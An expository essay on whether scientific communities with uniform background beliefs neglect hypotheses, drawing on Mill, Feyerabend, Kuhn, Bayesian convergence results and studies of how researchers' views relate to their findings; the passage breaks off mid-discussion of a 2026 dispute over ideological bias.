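# Cognitive diversity and shared priors in scientific communities: how uniform background beliefs can narrow inquiry

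## Background beliefs and the argument against uniform communities

Cognitive diversity is the variety of beliefs, methods, problem-solving habits and standards of evidence among the people who work on a subject. Philosophers of science have long argued over how much of it a scientific community needs, and part of that argument concerns beliefs that researchers bring from outside their work, such as beliefs about God. For example, a university geology department with no religious members and an institute whose members are all creationists might each send a party to the same canyon wall. The geologists see sandstone, shale and limestone that built up over hundreds of millions of years in deserts, rivers and shallow seas. The creationists believe, based on Genesis, that God made the world within roughly the last ten thousand years, and they see mostly deposits from Noah's flood. Radiometric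 dating, which estimates a rock's age from the decay of radioactive elements in it, supports the geologists, but no one in either party arrives expecting the other to be right.

### Beliefs and hypotheses

A background belief is one that a researcher holds before seeing the evidence in question and uses to interpret it. All researchers rely on such beliefs. Ripple marks in sandstone, for example, are evidence of running water only for someone who already believes that water made ripples in the past much as it does now. Thomas Kuhn (1962) gives a case from the history of electricity in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Compilers of early catalogues of electrical effects almost never recorded that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical to them. Later experimenters recognised it as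 electrical repulsion.

A worldview is a person's most general background beliefs, for example about God, nature or politics. Unbelievers have worldviews too. In *Worldviews and Science*, Mikael Stenmark counts secular humanism and scientific naturalism (roughly, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world that science studies) as worldviews, alongside Buddhism, Christianity and Islam.

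A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence. For example, a geologist might think it 30 percent likely that a bed of sandstone began as desert dunes before she looks at the grains under a microscope. The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses that a person or community has thought of and treats as possible. Good evidence can raise the probability people give to a hypothesis in this space, even one they rate at one in a thousand, but not to one that nobody has thought of.

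Researchers can also pursue or accept a hypothesis. Pursuing it means working on it, for example by designing a test, building an instrument or doing fieldwork. A chemist can pursue a hypothesis that she expects to fail, because a clean failure would be worth publishing. Accepting a claim means using it as a premise in one's work, whether or not one believes it. Engineers do this when they design a bridge with Newton's mechanics while knowing that Einstein's theory is more accurate. Much of the case against uniform communities depends on how closely pursuit follows belief. If researchers readily pursue hypotheses they do not believe, a department of atheists can test whatever a believer would have tested, so it loses little by having no believers.

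### Kinds of diversity

Two geologists differ in belief if one thinks an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and the other blames volcanoes. They differ in research topic if one works on river deltas and the other on earthquakes, though they may agree about everything. They differ in method if one dates a lava flow by its argon and the other dates the same flow by the direction of its magnetism. They differ in their standards of evidence if the same measurements convince one of them while the other wants a second laboratory to repeat them.

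A department can be uniform in one of these respects and very mixed in another. The one at the canyon has no religious members, but it might use a dozen methods and contain three competing views about the dinosaurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* lists background beliefs and worldviews separately from cognitive styles, such as those of "lumpers", who see one phenomenon where "splitters" see several. Presumably both styles are found among religious and non-religious people alike. Differences in standards of evidence are perhaps the most disruptive, since a community that cannot agree on what counts as a good result will have trouble settling anything. According to *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity* (2019), the need for shared standards limits how much cognitive diversity a scientific community can accommodate.

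Demographic diversity, meaning differences in traits such as sex, ethnicity and nationality, is distinct from diversity of belief. A woman from Lagos and a man from Oslo who trained in the same laboratory may share every belief that bears on their work, while two brothers may not. But demography and belief are correlated. In the survey behind The Conversation's *The challenges of being a religious scientist*, 23 percent of Black graduate students in science called themselves very religious, compared with 7.3 percent of white students. Recruiting more Black students would on average bring in more religious belief, but it would be an imprecise way to do so, since more than three-quarters of the Black students surveyed did not call themselves very religious.

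### The four premises

The argument against uniform communities is about diversity of belief. It runs as follows.

1. Prior beliefs affect which hypotheses researchers think of, pursue and accept.
2. In a uniform community these effects point the same way, so some hypotheses have no advocate.
3. Some of the neglected hypotheses are true, or would lead to discoveries.
4. Adding people with other beliefs would get those hypotheses tested at an acceptable cost.

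If all four premises hold, a community whose members share a worldview would learn more by admitting people who do not share it. The premises are not specific to any worldview, so the argument applies to atheists and young-Earth creationists alike.

Corvinak's *How the Lack of Diversity in Western Universities Jeopardizes Scientific Progress* (2022), an opinion piece, offers a popular version of the argument, criticizing secular universities. It partly blames a lack of diversity among scientists for the wide acceptance of the hypothesis that Christianity is a manifestation of mental illness. On this account, scientists with materialist worldviews had little reason to challenge an idea that confirmed what they already thought of faith, at a time when few people had studied religion and well-being. The piece is poor evidence about the history of psychiatry, but it does illustrate how a shared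 belief makes one hypothesis look so obvious that nobody tests the rival.

How much we should expect a prior belief to affect research depends on the belief. The compilers who left out the chaff had views about electricity, which unsurprisingly affected their catalogues. A view about God has no obvious bearing on research into the melting point of an alloy, though it might well affect research into why people pray.

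A hypothesis is more likely to end up with no advocate when researchers think alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten researchers has a 20 percent chance of taking some odd hypothesis seriously. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them takes it up is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If they all take it up or all ignore it, the chance is only 20 percent, even though each of them is as open-minded as before. Criticism among colleagues has a similar weakness, because there may be nobody to notice an assumption that everybody shares. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that discussion filters out individuals' idiosyncratic preferences. She thought it could also stop a set of assumptions from dominating merely because it is common or invisible, but only in communities that meet certain conditions,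 including a duty to let people in.

The premise that a community neglects some true hypothesis is trivially safe, because every community neglects an endless number of hypotheses, though nearly all of them are false. It matters more whether the missing people would bring good hypotheses, and the two parties at the canyon differ in this respect. A secular geologist who joined the institute would bring a hypothesis that the evidence strongly supports. A young-Earth creationist who joined the department might ask a useful question about a particular layer, but would also bring an age for the Earth that dating has already ruled out.

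Newcomers also take up salaries, laboratory time and patience that could have gone to hypotheses with better odds, and their contributions may not make up for this. According to *The Diversity Gap*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, quantitative studies sometimes find that diversity benefits knowledge, but they often find no effect and occasionally find a harmful one.

### Mill and Feyerabend

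The best-known precursor of the argument is John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill noticed how much people's confidence in their opinions depends on the people around them. He wrote that the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. He gave three reasons for hearing dissenters. The received opinion may be false. It may be true, but people who never hear it attacked forget the grounds for it and eventually what it means. Or the received opinion and its rival may each contain part of the truth, which Mill thought was the most common case, and dissenters then supply the part that others leave out.

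Mill also cared about who makes the objections. Hearing the other side's case from one's own teachers will not do, he thought; one has to hear it from "persons who actually believe them", who defend the arguments in earnest. This is an early answer to the suggestion that a department of atheists could do a believer's work for him. A person who tests a hypothesis out of duty may stop at the first bad result, where a believer would look for a way round it. Mill did allow a second best. Where an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some, and give them the best case that a skilful devil's advocate could make. (The devil's advocate argues against a proposed saint before the Catholic Church decides.)

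Mill was arguing mainly against silencing people, though, and a department can become entirely atheist without silencing anyone. Hiring dissenters goes further than letting them speak, and is more expensive. Mill also did not want every question to stay open. He said that in mathematics all the argument is on one side. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to keep growing as mankind improved, and regarded this as a gain with a drawback.

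A century later, Paul Feyerabend turned Mill's defence of variety into advice for scientists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, by 1967–8 his papers had come to focus on theoretical pluralism, the view that scientists should construct and defend as many alternative theories as possible, to give existing theories the best chance of failing. In *Against Method*, Feyerabend (1993) attacks the rule that new hypotheses must agree with established theories. Suppose a theory fits every observation so far, within the margin of error. A rival that differs from it only where nobody has looked, or by less than that margin, fits those observations just as well. Anyone who rejects the rival for contradicting the theory favours the theory because it came first. The rule would have excluded Newton's mechanics, which contradicts Galileo's law of falling bodies. Galileo's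 law makes their acceleration constant, but in Newton's theory it decreases very slightly with height.

Defenders of the rule sensibly object that a second theory with no advantage in the evidence takes time and manpower that researchers would do better to spend collecting new facts. Feyerabend sets out this objection and replies that some facts can't be discovered without the second theory. His example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. A particle draws its motion from the heat of the fluid around it, which the older, non-statistical form of the second law of thermodynamics forbids. To show the conflict directly, an experimenter would have had to follow the particle's exact path and measure the heat that the fluid gave up, and neither could be done precisely enough. The refutation came through a rival, the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion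 of molecules. Einstein used it to calculate the statistics of the jiggling, and only then did Svedberg and Perrin carry out the decisive experiments.

Feyerabend admitted that he could not know whether physicists would have seen the relevance of Brownian motion without the kinetic theory, but he guessed that they would have treated it as an oddity. Even so, the case is good support for the claim that a neglected hypothesis can lead to discoveries. It is weaker support for the claim that a community should recruit people with other worldviews, because the physicists needed to differ only about heat, not about God. Feyerabend himself would take alternatives from anywhere, including ancient myths and the fantasies of cranks, and he pointed out that Copernicus revived the Pythagorean idea of a moving Earth after others had dismissed it as ridiculous. That is true, but a department with one vacancy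 still has to choose which unorthodox view to add.

### Kuhn's defence of agreement

Kuhn thought that agreement lets a science get into detail. He used "paradigm" for a past achievement that a community takes as its model for further work, and "normal science" for research on that basis. By his account, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters in the first half of the eighteenth century. One group took attraction as basic and explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound. Another thought the two equally basic, and a third spoke of a fluid that ran through conductors. Once most electricians had accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory, they could stop arguing about foundations and build specialised equipment for narrower problems. Coulomb's law of electrical force is one result. Earlier measurements with ordinary pan balances had shown no simple regularity.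 Coulomb built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges, and its design made sense only because electricians already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

Kuhn wrote that normal science tries to force nature into a box, and that scientists often do not see what will not fit and often do not tolerate other people's new theories. He thought these drawbacks were worth accepting because commitment to a paradigm leads researchers to study a small part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never attempt, and because the restrictions loosen when the paradigm stops working.

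Kuhn's own history of electricity fits his argument a little awkwardly. The Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, came from researchers who believed electricity was a fluid, several of whom set out to bottle it. Kuhn says that someone exploring at random might never have found it, which seems right. But these researchers were one school among several, in a field that had not yet reached a consensus. If all the electricians of 1740 had regarded attraction as the basic effect, it is hard to see who would have tried to bottle electricity.

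In *Consolations for the Specialist*, his 1970 reply to Kuhn, Feyerabend argued that researchers should hold on to a promising theory through considerable difficulties, since theories improve and experiments go wrong, while others develop rivals to it. He asked where the competing theories that eventually overthrow normal science come from if it is as uniform as Kuhn claims. Nineteenth-century physics had three incompatible approaches at once, in mechanics, the theory of heat and electrodynamics, and Feyerabend thought the conflict between them brought down classical physics. Darrell Rowbottom, in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, similarly tries to reconcile Kuhn with Karl Popper, who held that scientists should attack dominant theories. Rowbottom asks what mix of attackers and defenders a group needs, instead of how each scientist should behave.

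Kuhn's defence covers agreement on theory, method and standards of evidence, but not obviously agreement about religion. Franklin's followers could share his theory without sharing a church, and shared atheism would not have helped Coulomb build his apparatus. A community could have nearly all the agreement Kuhn asks for and still contain many different worldviews, unless the newcomers' worldview led them to reject the shared theory too, as a young-Earth creationist's would in a geology department. Kuhn did think worldviews could matter early in a science. He wrote that before researchers agree on a theory, the beliefs they need to interpret their facts must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a current metaphysic or from personal accident. He left open which parts of social science had passed that stage. If he was right, a shared worldview should narrow inquiry most in young and unsettled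 fields, and hardly at all in a field like electrostatics.

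## How a shared prior keeps a hypothesis untested

Suppose a researcher wonders whether an old gout drug slows a common form of dementia. The drug reduces inflammation, and most of her colleagues believe that inflammation has nothing to do with the disease, so they put the probability that the drug works at one in a thousand. She trained in a field where people think inflammation causes many diseases, and she puts it at one in five. We can use these made-up numbers to work out how a low prior affects whether a hypothesis gets tested.

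### Bayes' rule and the first trial

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of one in a thousand is odds of 1 to 999, and one in five is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it is the last factor in Bayes' rule, P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)].

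Say that a small trial of the drug has a 75 percent chance of a good result if the drug works, and a 25 percent chance if it does not. A good result then multiplies everyone's odds by 3, and a bad one divides them by 3. If the trials are independent, a run of good results changes the three priors like this:

| Good results in a row | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 5 | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
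| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 43% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 69% | 0% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 95% | 0% |
| 6 | 42% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 7 | 69% | 99.8% | 0% |

The colleagues need seven good results before they think the drug is more likely to work than not, while the researcher needs two. Each good result triples their odds, so six multiply the colleagues' odds by only 729, and seven by 2,187. A colleague who gave the drug a probability of exactly zero would never change his mind, because tripling zero gives zero.

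As long as results keep coming in, a low prior only delays agreement. But trials cost money. Suppose a foundation pays only for trials of hypotheses that its reviewers consider more than 5 percent likely. If all the reviewers start at one in a thousand, the foundation never pays for a first trial, and their estimate never changes, although four good results would have raised it above 5 percent. No reviewer is being closed-minded, and there is no evidence for or against the drug.

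If the researcher can instead get money based on her own estimate, she runs the trials and her colleagues read the results. If the first four are good, the foundation starts paying too. It does not matter much whether she believes in the drug or doubts it but is willing to test it, as long as somebody runs the first trial.

The 5 percent rule is crude. A sensible foundation would also consider the cost of a trial and the value of a success, and it might pay for a cheap test of a cure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. But any foundation with a limited budget needs a cutoff, and a hypothesis that every reviewer places below it stays untested.

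### The theorems on convergence of opinion

Many Bayesians are not very worried about differences between priors because they think shared evidence will remove them. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem to this effect in 1962. As Nielsen and Stewart explain in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the theorem applies to two people who see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question they are considering, and who give probability zero to exactly the same events. Each of them should then be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event shrinks towards zero.

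Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a similar result for probabilities attached to the sentences of a formal language. They call it "dogmatism" to give probability zero to a sentence that could be true, since no evidence can then raise it. Two people who are dogmatic about the same sentences will, with probability 1, end up agreeing with each other and believing what is true. This requires that for any two ways the world might be, some sentence they get to check is true in one and false in the other.

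The researcher and her colleagues easily meet the condition about zeros. Whether their opinions merge doesn't depend on how far apart they start. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, the theorem can cover two people who give a hypothesis probabilities of 99 percent and 1 percent, but not two who give it zero and one in a million.

It is harder to say how often real people meet this condition. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* proves that two priors drawn at random, about an endless series of observations, have zero probability of merging. One person will almost surely be certain of things that the other thinks impossible. Scientists, though, get many of their priors from the same textbooks rather than at random. The philosopher John Earman suggested that decisions about what to rule out may even help to define a scientific community, in which case its members would meet the condition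 automatically. But if something they have all ruled out is true, the theorems do not guarantee that they will agree. The theorems guarantee agreement only with probability 1 according to the members' own priors, which give the actual world a probability of zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a rule called regularity, which says that everything logically possible should get a probability above zero. The rule is hard to follow. For example, someone who thinks every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 is equally likely gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair, yet nothing seems wrong with her prior. Gaifman and Snir also showed that for any prior definable in their system, there is a less dogmatic but more complex one, so no such prior is open to everything.

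For a community with a funding rule, however, I would put the weight on a different condition, the one about evidence.

The theorems assume that evidence keeps arriving. Blackwell and Dubins's two people observe an endless stream of data that doesn't depend on anyone getting a grant. The researcher and her colleagues would come to agree if trials of the gout drug went on forever, but without trials she stays at 20 percent and they stay at 0.1 percent. Gaifman and Snir add that, without further assumptions, one cannot even estimate how long the long run is.

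### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Someone had at least thought of the gout drug, but Bayesians also have to deal with hypotheses that nobody has thought of. They usually lump these together in a catch-all, "something else". In *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing*, Dellsén describes a physicist who divides her probability among the theories she knows and the catch-all, so that the total is 1. For example, she might give 60 percent to one theory, 30 percent to a second and 10 percent to something else. Then a colleague proposes a third theory, which the physicist finds surprisingly good. She gives it 25 percent and keeps 5 percent for whatever is still missing. That leaves 70 percent for the two old theories, down from 90. If she still thinks the first is twice as likely as the second, they fall to about 47 and 23 percent, though she has made no new observations.

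Something like this happened after Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905. Over the next ten years, as Dellsén recounts, European physicists became more confident in it and less confident in older theories such as Hendrik Lorentz's, which relied on an ether, a medium that was supposed to fill space and carry light. They gathered almost no new evidence on the question. Einstein's paper reported no experiments, but it offered a better explanation of known puzzles, such as why nobody had detected the Earth's motion through the ether.

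The catch-all makes the probabilities add up to one but does little else. It has no clear likelihood ratio, because nobody can say how probable a result would be if the truth were something unspecified. It is also no use to a foundation, because nobody can design an experiment to test it. A physicist in 1904 might have given "something else" 10 percent, well above the threshold, and still have had no experiment to propose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative in which people give probabilities only on the assumption that the truth is among the theories they have considered. They then don't have to invent a figure for the catch-all, but they have no estimate of the chance that they have all missed something.

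In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued, in Votsis's summary, that scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held. The ether theorists before 1905 are a fair example. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are very unlikely to have done better, and he used this to argue against scientific realism, roughly the view that our most successful theories are at least approximately true.

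Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report Juha Saatsi's complaint that Stanford's argument is not as new as it looks. Philosophers had long argued that successful past theories turned out false, so ours probably will too. Mizrahi replies that if scientists have always overlooked alternatives, philosophers have presumably always overlooked objections, so by the same reasoning nobody should believe Stanford's antirealism either. This reply is neat, but it doesn't show that scientists have thought of every alternative.

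Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the objection that individual scientists may fail to think of an alternative without science as a whole failing to do so. The strength of this objection presumably depends on how much the scientists differ, since a large group whose members all overlook the same things does little better than one person.

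Stanford's argument is awkward for anyone who wants to recruit people with other worldviews. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes him blaming scientists' failures to conceive of alternatives on our "cognitive constitutions or faculties", which newcomers share. Other critics, according to *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (2022), explain these failures by the scientists' circumstances. If these critics are right, different people would help. But the recruits might not need a different view of God or nature, since Einstein had trained as a physicist, like the people who missed relativity.

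### The best of a biased set

Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, argues that where hypotheses come from matters if scientists test them by comparing them with their rivals. Philosophers of science used to say that it does not matter, because testing will remove the bad ones. But scientists can compare a hypothesis only with rivals that someone has worked out. If men in a deeply sexist culture produced every available theory of female behaviour, then perfectly fair tests will pick out the best of the sexist theories, and that theory will look better supported as it survives further tests.

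Her most vivid case, which she takes from the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling, is the nineteenth-century attempt to explain women's supposedly lower intelligence by measuring heads. Scientists first tried brain size, but by that measure elephants should be cleverer than people. The ratio of brain to body favoured women, so they quickly dropped it. They also tried the ratio of facial bones to cranial bones, but birds were a counterexample. They then settled on the frontal lobes, which they thought were larger in men, until new research pointed to the parietal lobes, which they had thought were larger in women. They re-examined the data and found that women's parietal lobes were smaller after all. Some of this was cheating, but much of it was ordinary testing, in which scientists rejected a hypothesis because of a counterexample. No one tested the assumption behind all these hypotheses, that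 women were less intelligent by nature.

Dellsén thinks that Okruhlik overstates how comparative science is. Scientists say that human-caused climate change is very probably true, not only that it is a better theory than its rivals. If theories are judged this way, one might fail even with no known rival. But he supports her conclusion with an argument from the catch-all hypothesis. A good new rival lowers the probability of the old theories, so when nobody is inclined to look for a theory's rivals, it keeps a higher probability than it otherwise would, even if everyone evaluates the evidence flawlessly. He cites Elisabeth Lloyd's review of 21 evolutionary explanations of the female orgasm. All but one assumed that it was an adaptation, something natural selection had favoured, though the evidence gave no reason to prefer that explanation to the view that it was a by-product of something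 else.

A new rival hypothesis from someone with an unusual motive can also lead people away from the truth. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who took fees from the tobacco industry, proposed that early lung cancer causes smoking, because people smoke to relieve an irritation they are not aware of. Anyone who took this seriously would have become less confident that smoking causes lung cancer.

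A review of *Biology and Society*, the volume in which Okruhlik's essay appeared, raises a further doubt. Her examples often come from areas where the evidence was so thin that people recognised the theories as speculative at the time, so these examples may not be typical of science. This seems a reasonable limit on the argument, because where evidence is plentiful, a bad set of hypotheses tends to fail as a whole, and people notice that they need a new one.

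Okruhlik grants that men could logically have produced the rival theories, but she thinks it no coincidence that the theories appeared as more women entered science. In her account, the scientific community gains by including people whose social and political viewpoint differs from the usual one. She does not claim that women think differently from men.

### Background assumptions and early stone tools

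In the drug example, everyone agreed that a good result multiplies the odds by 3. Real researchers may also disagree about that number. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in which two polling experts follow an election between one party, with candidates 1 and 2, and another, with candidates 3 and 4. Both experts learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert had thought candidate 1 was the weaker of the first party's pair and candidate 3 the stronger of the second's, so he lowers the first party's chance of winning from 42 percent to 33. The second expert had thought candidate 1 was the strongest of all four, and raises the first party's chance from 58 percent to 67. Both followed Bayes' rule correctly, but their estimates are further apart after the same news.

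Helen Longino made this dependence central to her account of science, holding that data support a hypothesis only in the light of background assumptions that connect the two. The best-known illustration, from a 1983 paper with Ruth Doell that Okruhlik summarises, concerns how our ancestors came to use tools. On the "man the hunter" account, men developed tools for hunting, and the chipped stones archaeologists find are the main evidence. On the "woman the gatherer" account, women developed tools because pregnancy, breastfeeding and feeding small children put them under greater nutritional stress. They would have used sticks and reeds long before stone, to dig, to carry and prepare food, and to fend off predators.

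Whether a chipped stone favors one of the two accounts depends on what an archaeologist already assumes. Someone who assumes that male hunting drove human evolution might think the stone three times more probable if tools began with hunting than if they began with gathering. Someone who assumes that the first tools were sticks, which rarely survive, might think it equally probable either way. Ten more stones would make the first archaeologist almost certain that tools began with hunting but would not change the second's view. Dellsén adds that gatherers could also have used the stones to prepare plants.

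According to Dellsén, nobody seriously challenged the hunting account until women entered evolutionary anthropology in large numbers in the 1970s. But the challenge rested partly on evidence, since some research suggested that women's gathering supplied up to 80 percent of the diet in what people had called hunter-gatherer societies. Okruhlik argues that the gathering account made people notice how much the hunting account had assumed. She does not claim that the gathering account is true, and it has assumptions of its own.

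Assumptions can also affect which evidence people collect. Okruhlik describes a study of rhesus monkeys by the primatologist Carpenter, who believed that dominant males kept a troop in order and tested this by removing them. He did not remove other monkeys for comparison, so he could not tell whether the troop was reacting to the loss of its dominant males or would have reacted to any loss. A colleague who doubted the assumption would probably have suggested this comparison.

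Okruhlik accepts that background assumptions can themselves be tested, so their influence does not make evidence hopelessly subjective. An archaeologist can measure what living foragers eat, or look for traces of plants and meat on a stone tool's edge. But she has to notice the assumption first, and Longino relied on criticism from people who do not share an assumption to expose it.

### Priors that past evidence has earned

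Many low shared priors are right. A physicist who won't look at plans for a perpetual-motion machine is relying on a long record of failures. In the drug example, a hypothesis that started at even odds and then had six more bad results than good would stand at 1 to 729. If the colleagues' 1 to 999 came from a record like that, they would be reasonable to demand seven good results before believing in the drug. Geologists' low prior for a young Earth rests on accumulated evidence in much the same way.

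Low priors also save effort. Suppose the researcher keeps running trials until her own estimate falls below 5 percent, which happens once she has had two more bad results than good. If the drug is useless, she stops after four trials on average. If it works, there is a 1 in 9 chance that bad luck will make her give up on it. If many researchers like her each test a different drug, and one in five of the drugs works, the community runs about 18 trials of useless drugs for every useful one it finds. If the colleagues are right and only one in a thousand works, it runs about 4,500. So whether a community should welcome people with unusual priors depends heavily on whose priors are closer to the truth, which is hard to know before running the trials.

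Researchers can sometimes check where a low prior came from. Geologists can name the measurements that ruled out a young Earth. If Corvinak is right that few people had studied religion and well-being when psychiatrists treated Christianity as a kind of illness, the psychiatrists had no such results to name. The drug researcher's colleagues would have to name the evidence that persuaded them inflammation was irrelevant.

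A failed search for alternatives can count as evidence too. Dellsén mentions string theory, a proposed account of the basic constituents of matter. Physicists' repeated failure to find a plausible alternative has arguably made them more confident that there isn't one. But a failed search is weaker evidence that no alternative exists if the searchers all had the same training and looked in the same places.

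Even a prior based on evidence can be wrong, because that evidence may have been misleading by chance. If every researcher initially gives a drug a one in five chance of being useful and reads the same results, the community drops a useful drug 1 time in 9, and then nobody runs the trial that would have corrected the mistake. Models of communities whose members choose what to test show the same kind of failure. In the drug example, one colleague who started at even odds would keep testing until she had seen three more bad results than good. That would cut the chance of losing a useful drug to 1 in 27, but would require two extra trials, on average, for each useless one.

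## Whether researchers' beliefs show in their results

The researchers in the invented drug example let their beliefs decide what they tested, but real scientists might be better at setting their beliefs aside. Surveys can show whether scientists with different beliefs do different work, and experiments can show whether they reach different answers from the same data.

### Psychologists' traits and theories

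Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, emailed 278,692 addresses of people who had published in psychology journals, and 7,973 people completed their survey. Respondents used a slider to give their views on 16 disputed themes, including whether personality is stable throughout life and whether short-term memory exists or is only a theoretical construct. They also filled in questionnaires about their cognitive traits, such as how vividly they picture things and how well they tolerate ambiguity.

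Tolerance of ambiguity was related to more of the themes than any other trait. Psychologists with more of it were less inclined to see people as rational and self-interested or to think computers a useful analogy for the mind, and more inclined to explain behaviour by people's social surroundings. But these relationships are weak. The correlations between traits and themes that passed a strict test for chance ranged in size from 0.04 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 means that someone in the upper half for tolerance of ambiguity has about a 56 percent chance of being in the lower half for belief in rational self-interest, compared with 50 percent if there were no relationship.

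Sulik and colleagues compared respondents in pairs to check whether traits and views were linked only because certain kinds of people go into certain fields, each with its own opinions. Pairs with similar traits tended to hold similar views even after the researchers adjusted for research areas, topics and methods. For respondents who agreed, the researchers also linked the answers to publication records. People with similar views or traits wrote slightly more similar papers and cited slightly more similar work. But sharing a research area predicted similar citations about nine times as strongly as sharing views did, and nearly a hundred times as strongly as sharing traits did.

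These results don't establish that the traits caused the views. A student who likes tidy answers might choose a laboratory that builds mathematical models, or she might come to like tidy answers after several years there. For one item on the ambiguity scale, respondents were asked whether there is a clear difference between right and wrong. That sounds more like an opinion than a cognitive trait, so the survey may partly be correlating opinions with other opinions. Only 3 percent of the people invited took part, and they had published more than those who did not. Sulik and colleagues expect similar patterns in other sciences but surveyed only psychologists.

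The link between researchers' views and their methods may matter more to the argument against uniform communities than their traits do. Psychologists who scan brains considered social surroundings less important than other psychologists did. Families are hard to study with a brain scanner, but that difficulty is not evidence that they have little effect on behaviour. A department that hired only psychologists who scan brains would probably end up with a shared background belief about the importance of social surroundings, without anyone intending it.

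### One dataset and 71 teams

The psychologists Sulik studied were mostly working on different questions. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams of researchers whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They gave every team the same data, from a long-running survey that asks people in many countries whether their government should provide things like jobs, health care and housing. Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then designed its own analysis.

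The 71 teams that produced results ran 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates ranged from large negative effects of immigration to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues found that the researchers' expertise, prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted the results. More than 95 percent of the variation remained unexplained, even after they had catalogued all of the teams' decisions they could identify.

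Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined the same experiment and reached a different conclusion. Before starting work, the 158 researchers in the 71 teams had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. Opponents of immigration were so rare that one strong opponent was usually enough to put a team in the anti-immigration group.

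The average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderates and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. These differences are small compared with the spread of all the estimates, a tenth of which were below −0.071 and a tenth above 0.052. The teams differed more at the extremes, with 11.9 percent of the anti-immigration teams' estimates negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 percent of the pro-immigration teams'. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams' averages grew from 0.033 to 0.085.

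Borjas and Breznau think the gap arises mainly from how teams designed their analyses. They picked out five decisions, including whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by the number arriving, and whether to use every available country. The teams combined these decisions in 58 ways. Borjas and Breznau averaged the results for each combination and found that the anti-immigration teams tended to choose combinations with low averages. They calculate that this accounts for 68 percent of the 0.085 gap.

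That figure may be too high, because when only one team used a combination, the combination's average is that team's own result. Only the anti-immigration teams, of which there were nine, used the combinations with the lowest averages. Borjas and Breznau also have no record of the analyses that teams tried and discarded, so they cannot say whether anyone, knowingly or not, picked a design for the answer it gave.

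The 2022 study compared teams of different politics while holding many of their design decisions fixed. If politics affects results through those decisions, this would explain why the study missed the effect. A comparison of rich and poor people's lifespans would have a similar problem if it included only people with the same diet and the same doctor.

Borjas and Breznau also knew what the researchers expected to find. Just over half expected immigration to reduce support for social policies somewhat, but these expectations had no significant effect on the average estimates and almost no connection with views on immigration law. So if something biased the teams, it was their politics rather than their prior for the hypothesis. A supporter of immigration might want either answer. A commenter on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post critical of the study, mentions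 libertarian friends who favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programmes.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but do not think they show ideological bias. Their main objections concern the adjustment for discipline. Without any adjustments, and with each team counting equally, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is about 0.05 (standard error 0.03), according to the *Supplementary Materials* that Borjas and Breznau (2026) published with their paper. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. With an adjustment for discipline alone, the gap is about 0.10 (standard error 0.04).

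Adjusting for a team's discipline can reveal a real effect of its views on immigration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that political scientists' usual methods give estimates 0.12 higher than sociologists' methods do. Suppose also that within each discipline, pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.06 higher than anti-immigration teams. If three-quarters of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists and three-quarters of the anti-immigration teams are political scientists, the two groups have the same average estimate. The effect of their views would appear only when teams were compared within a discipline.

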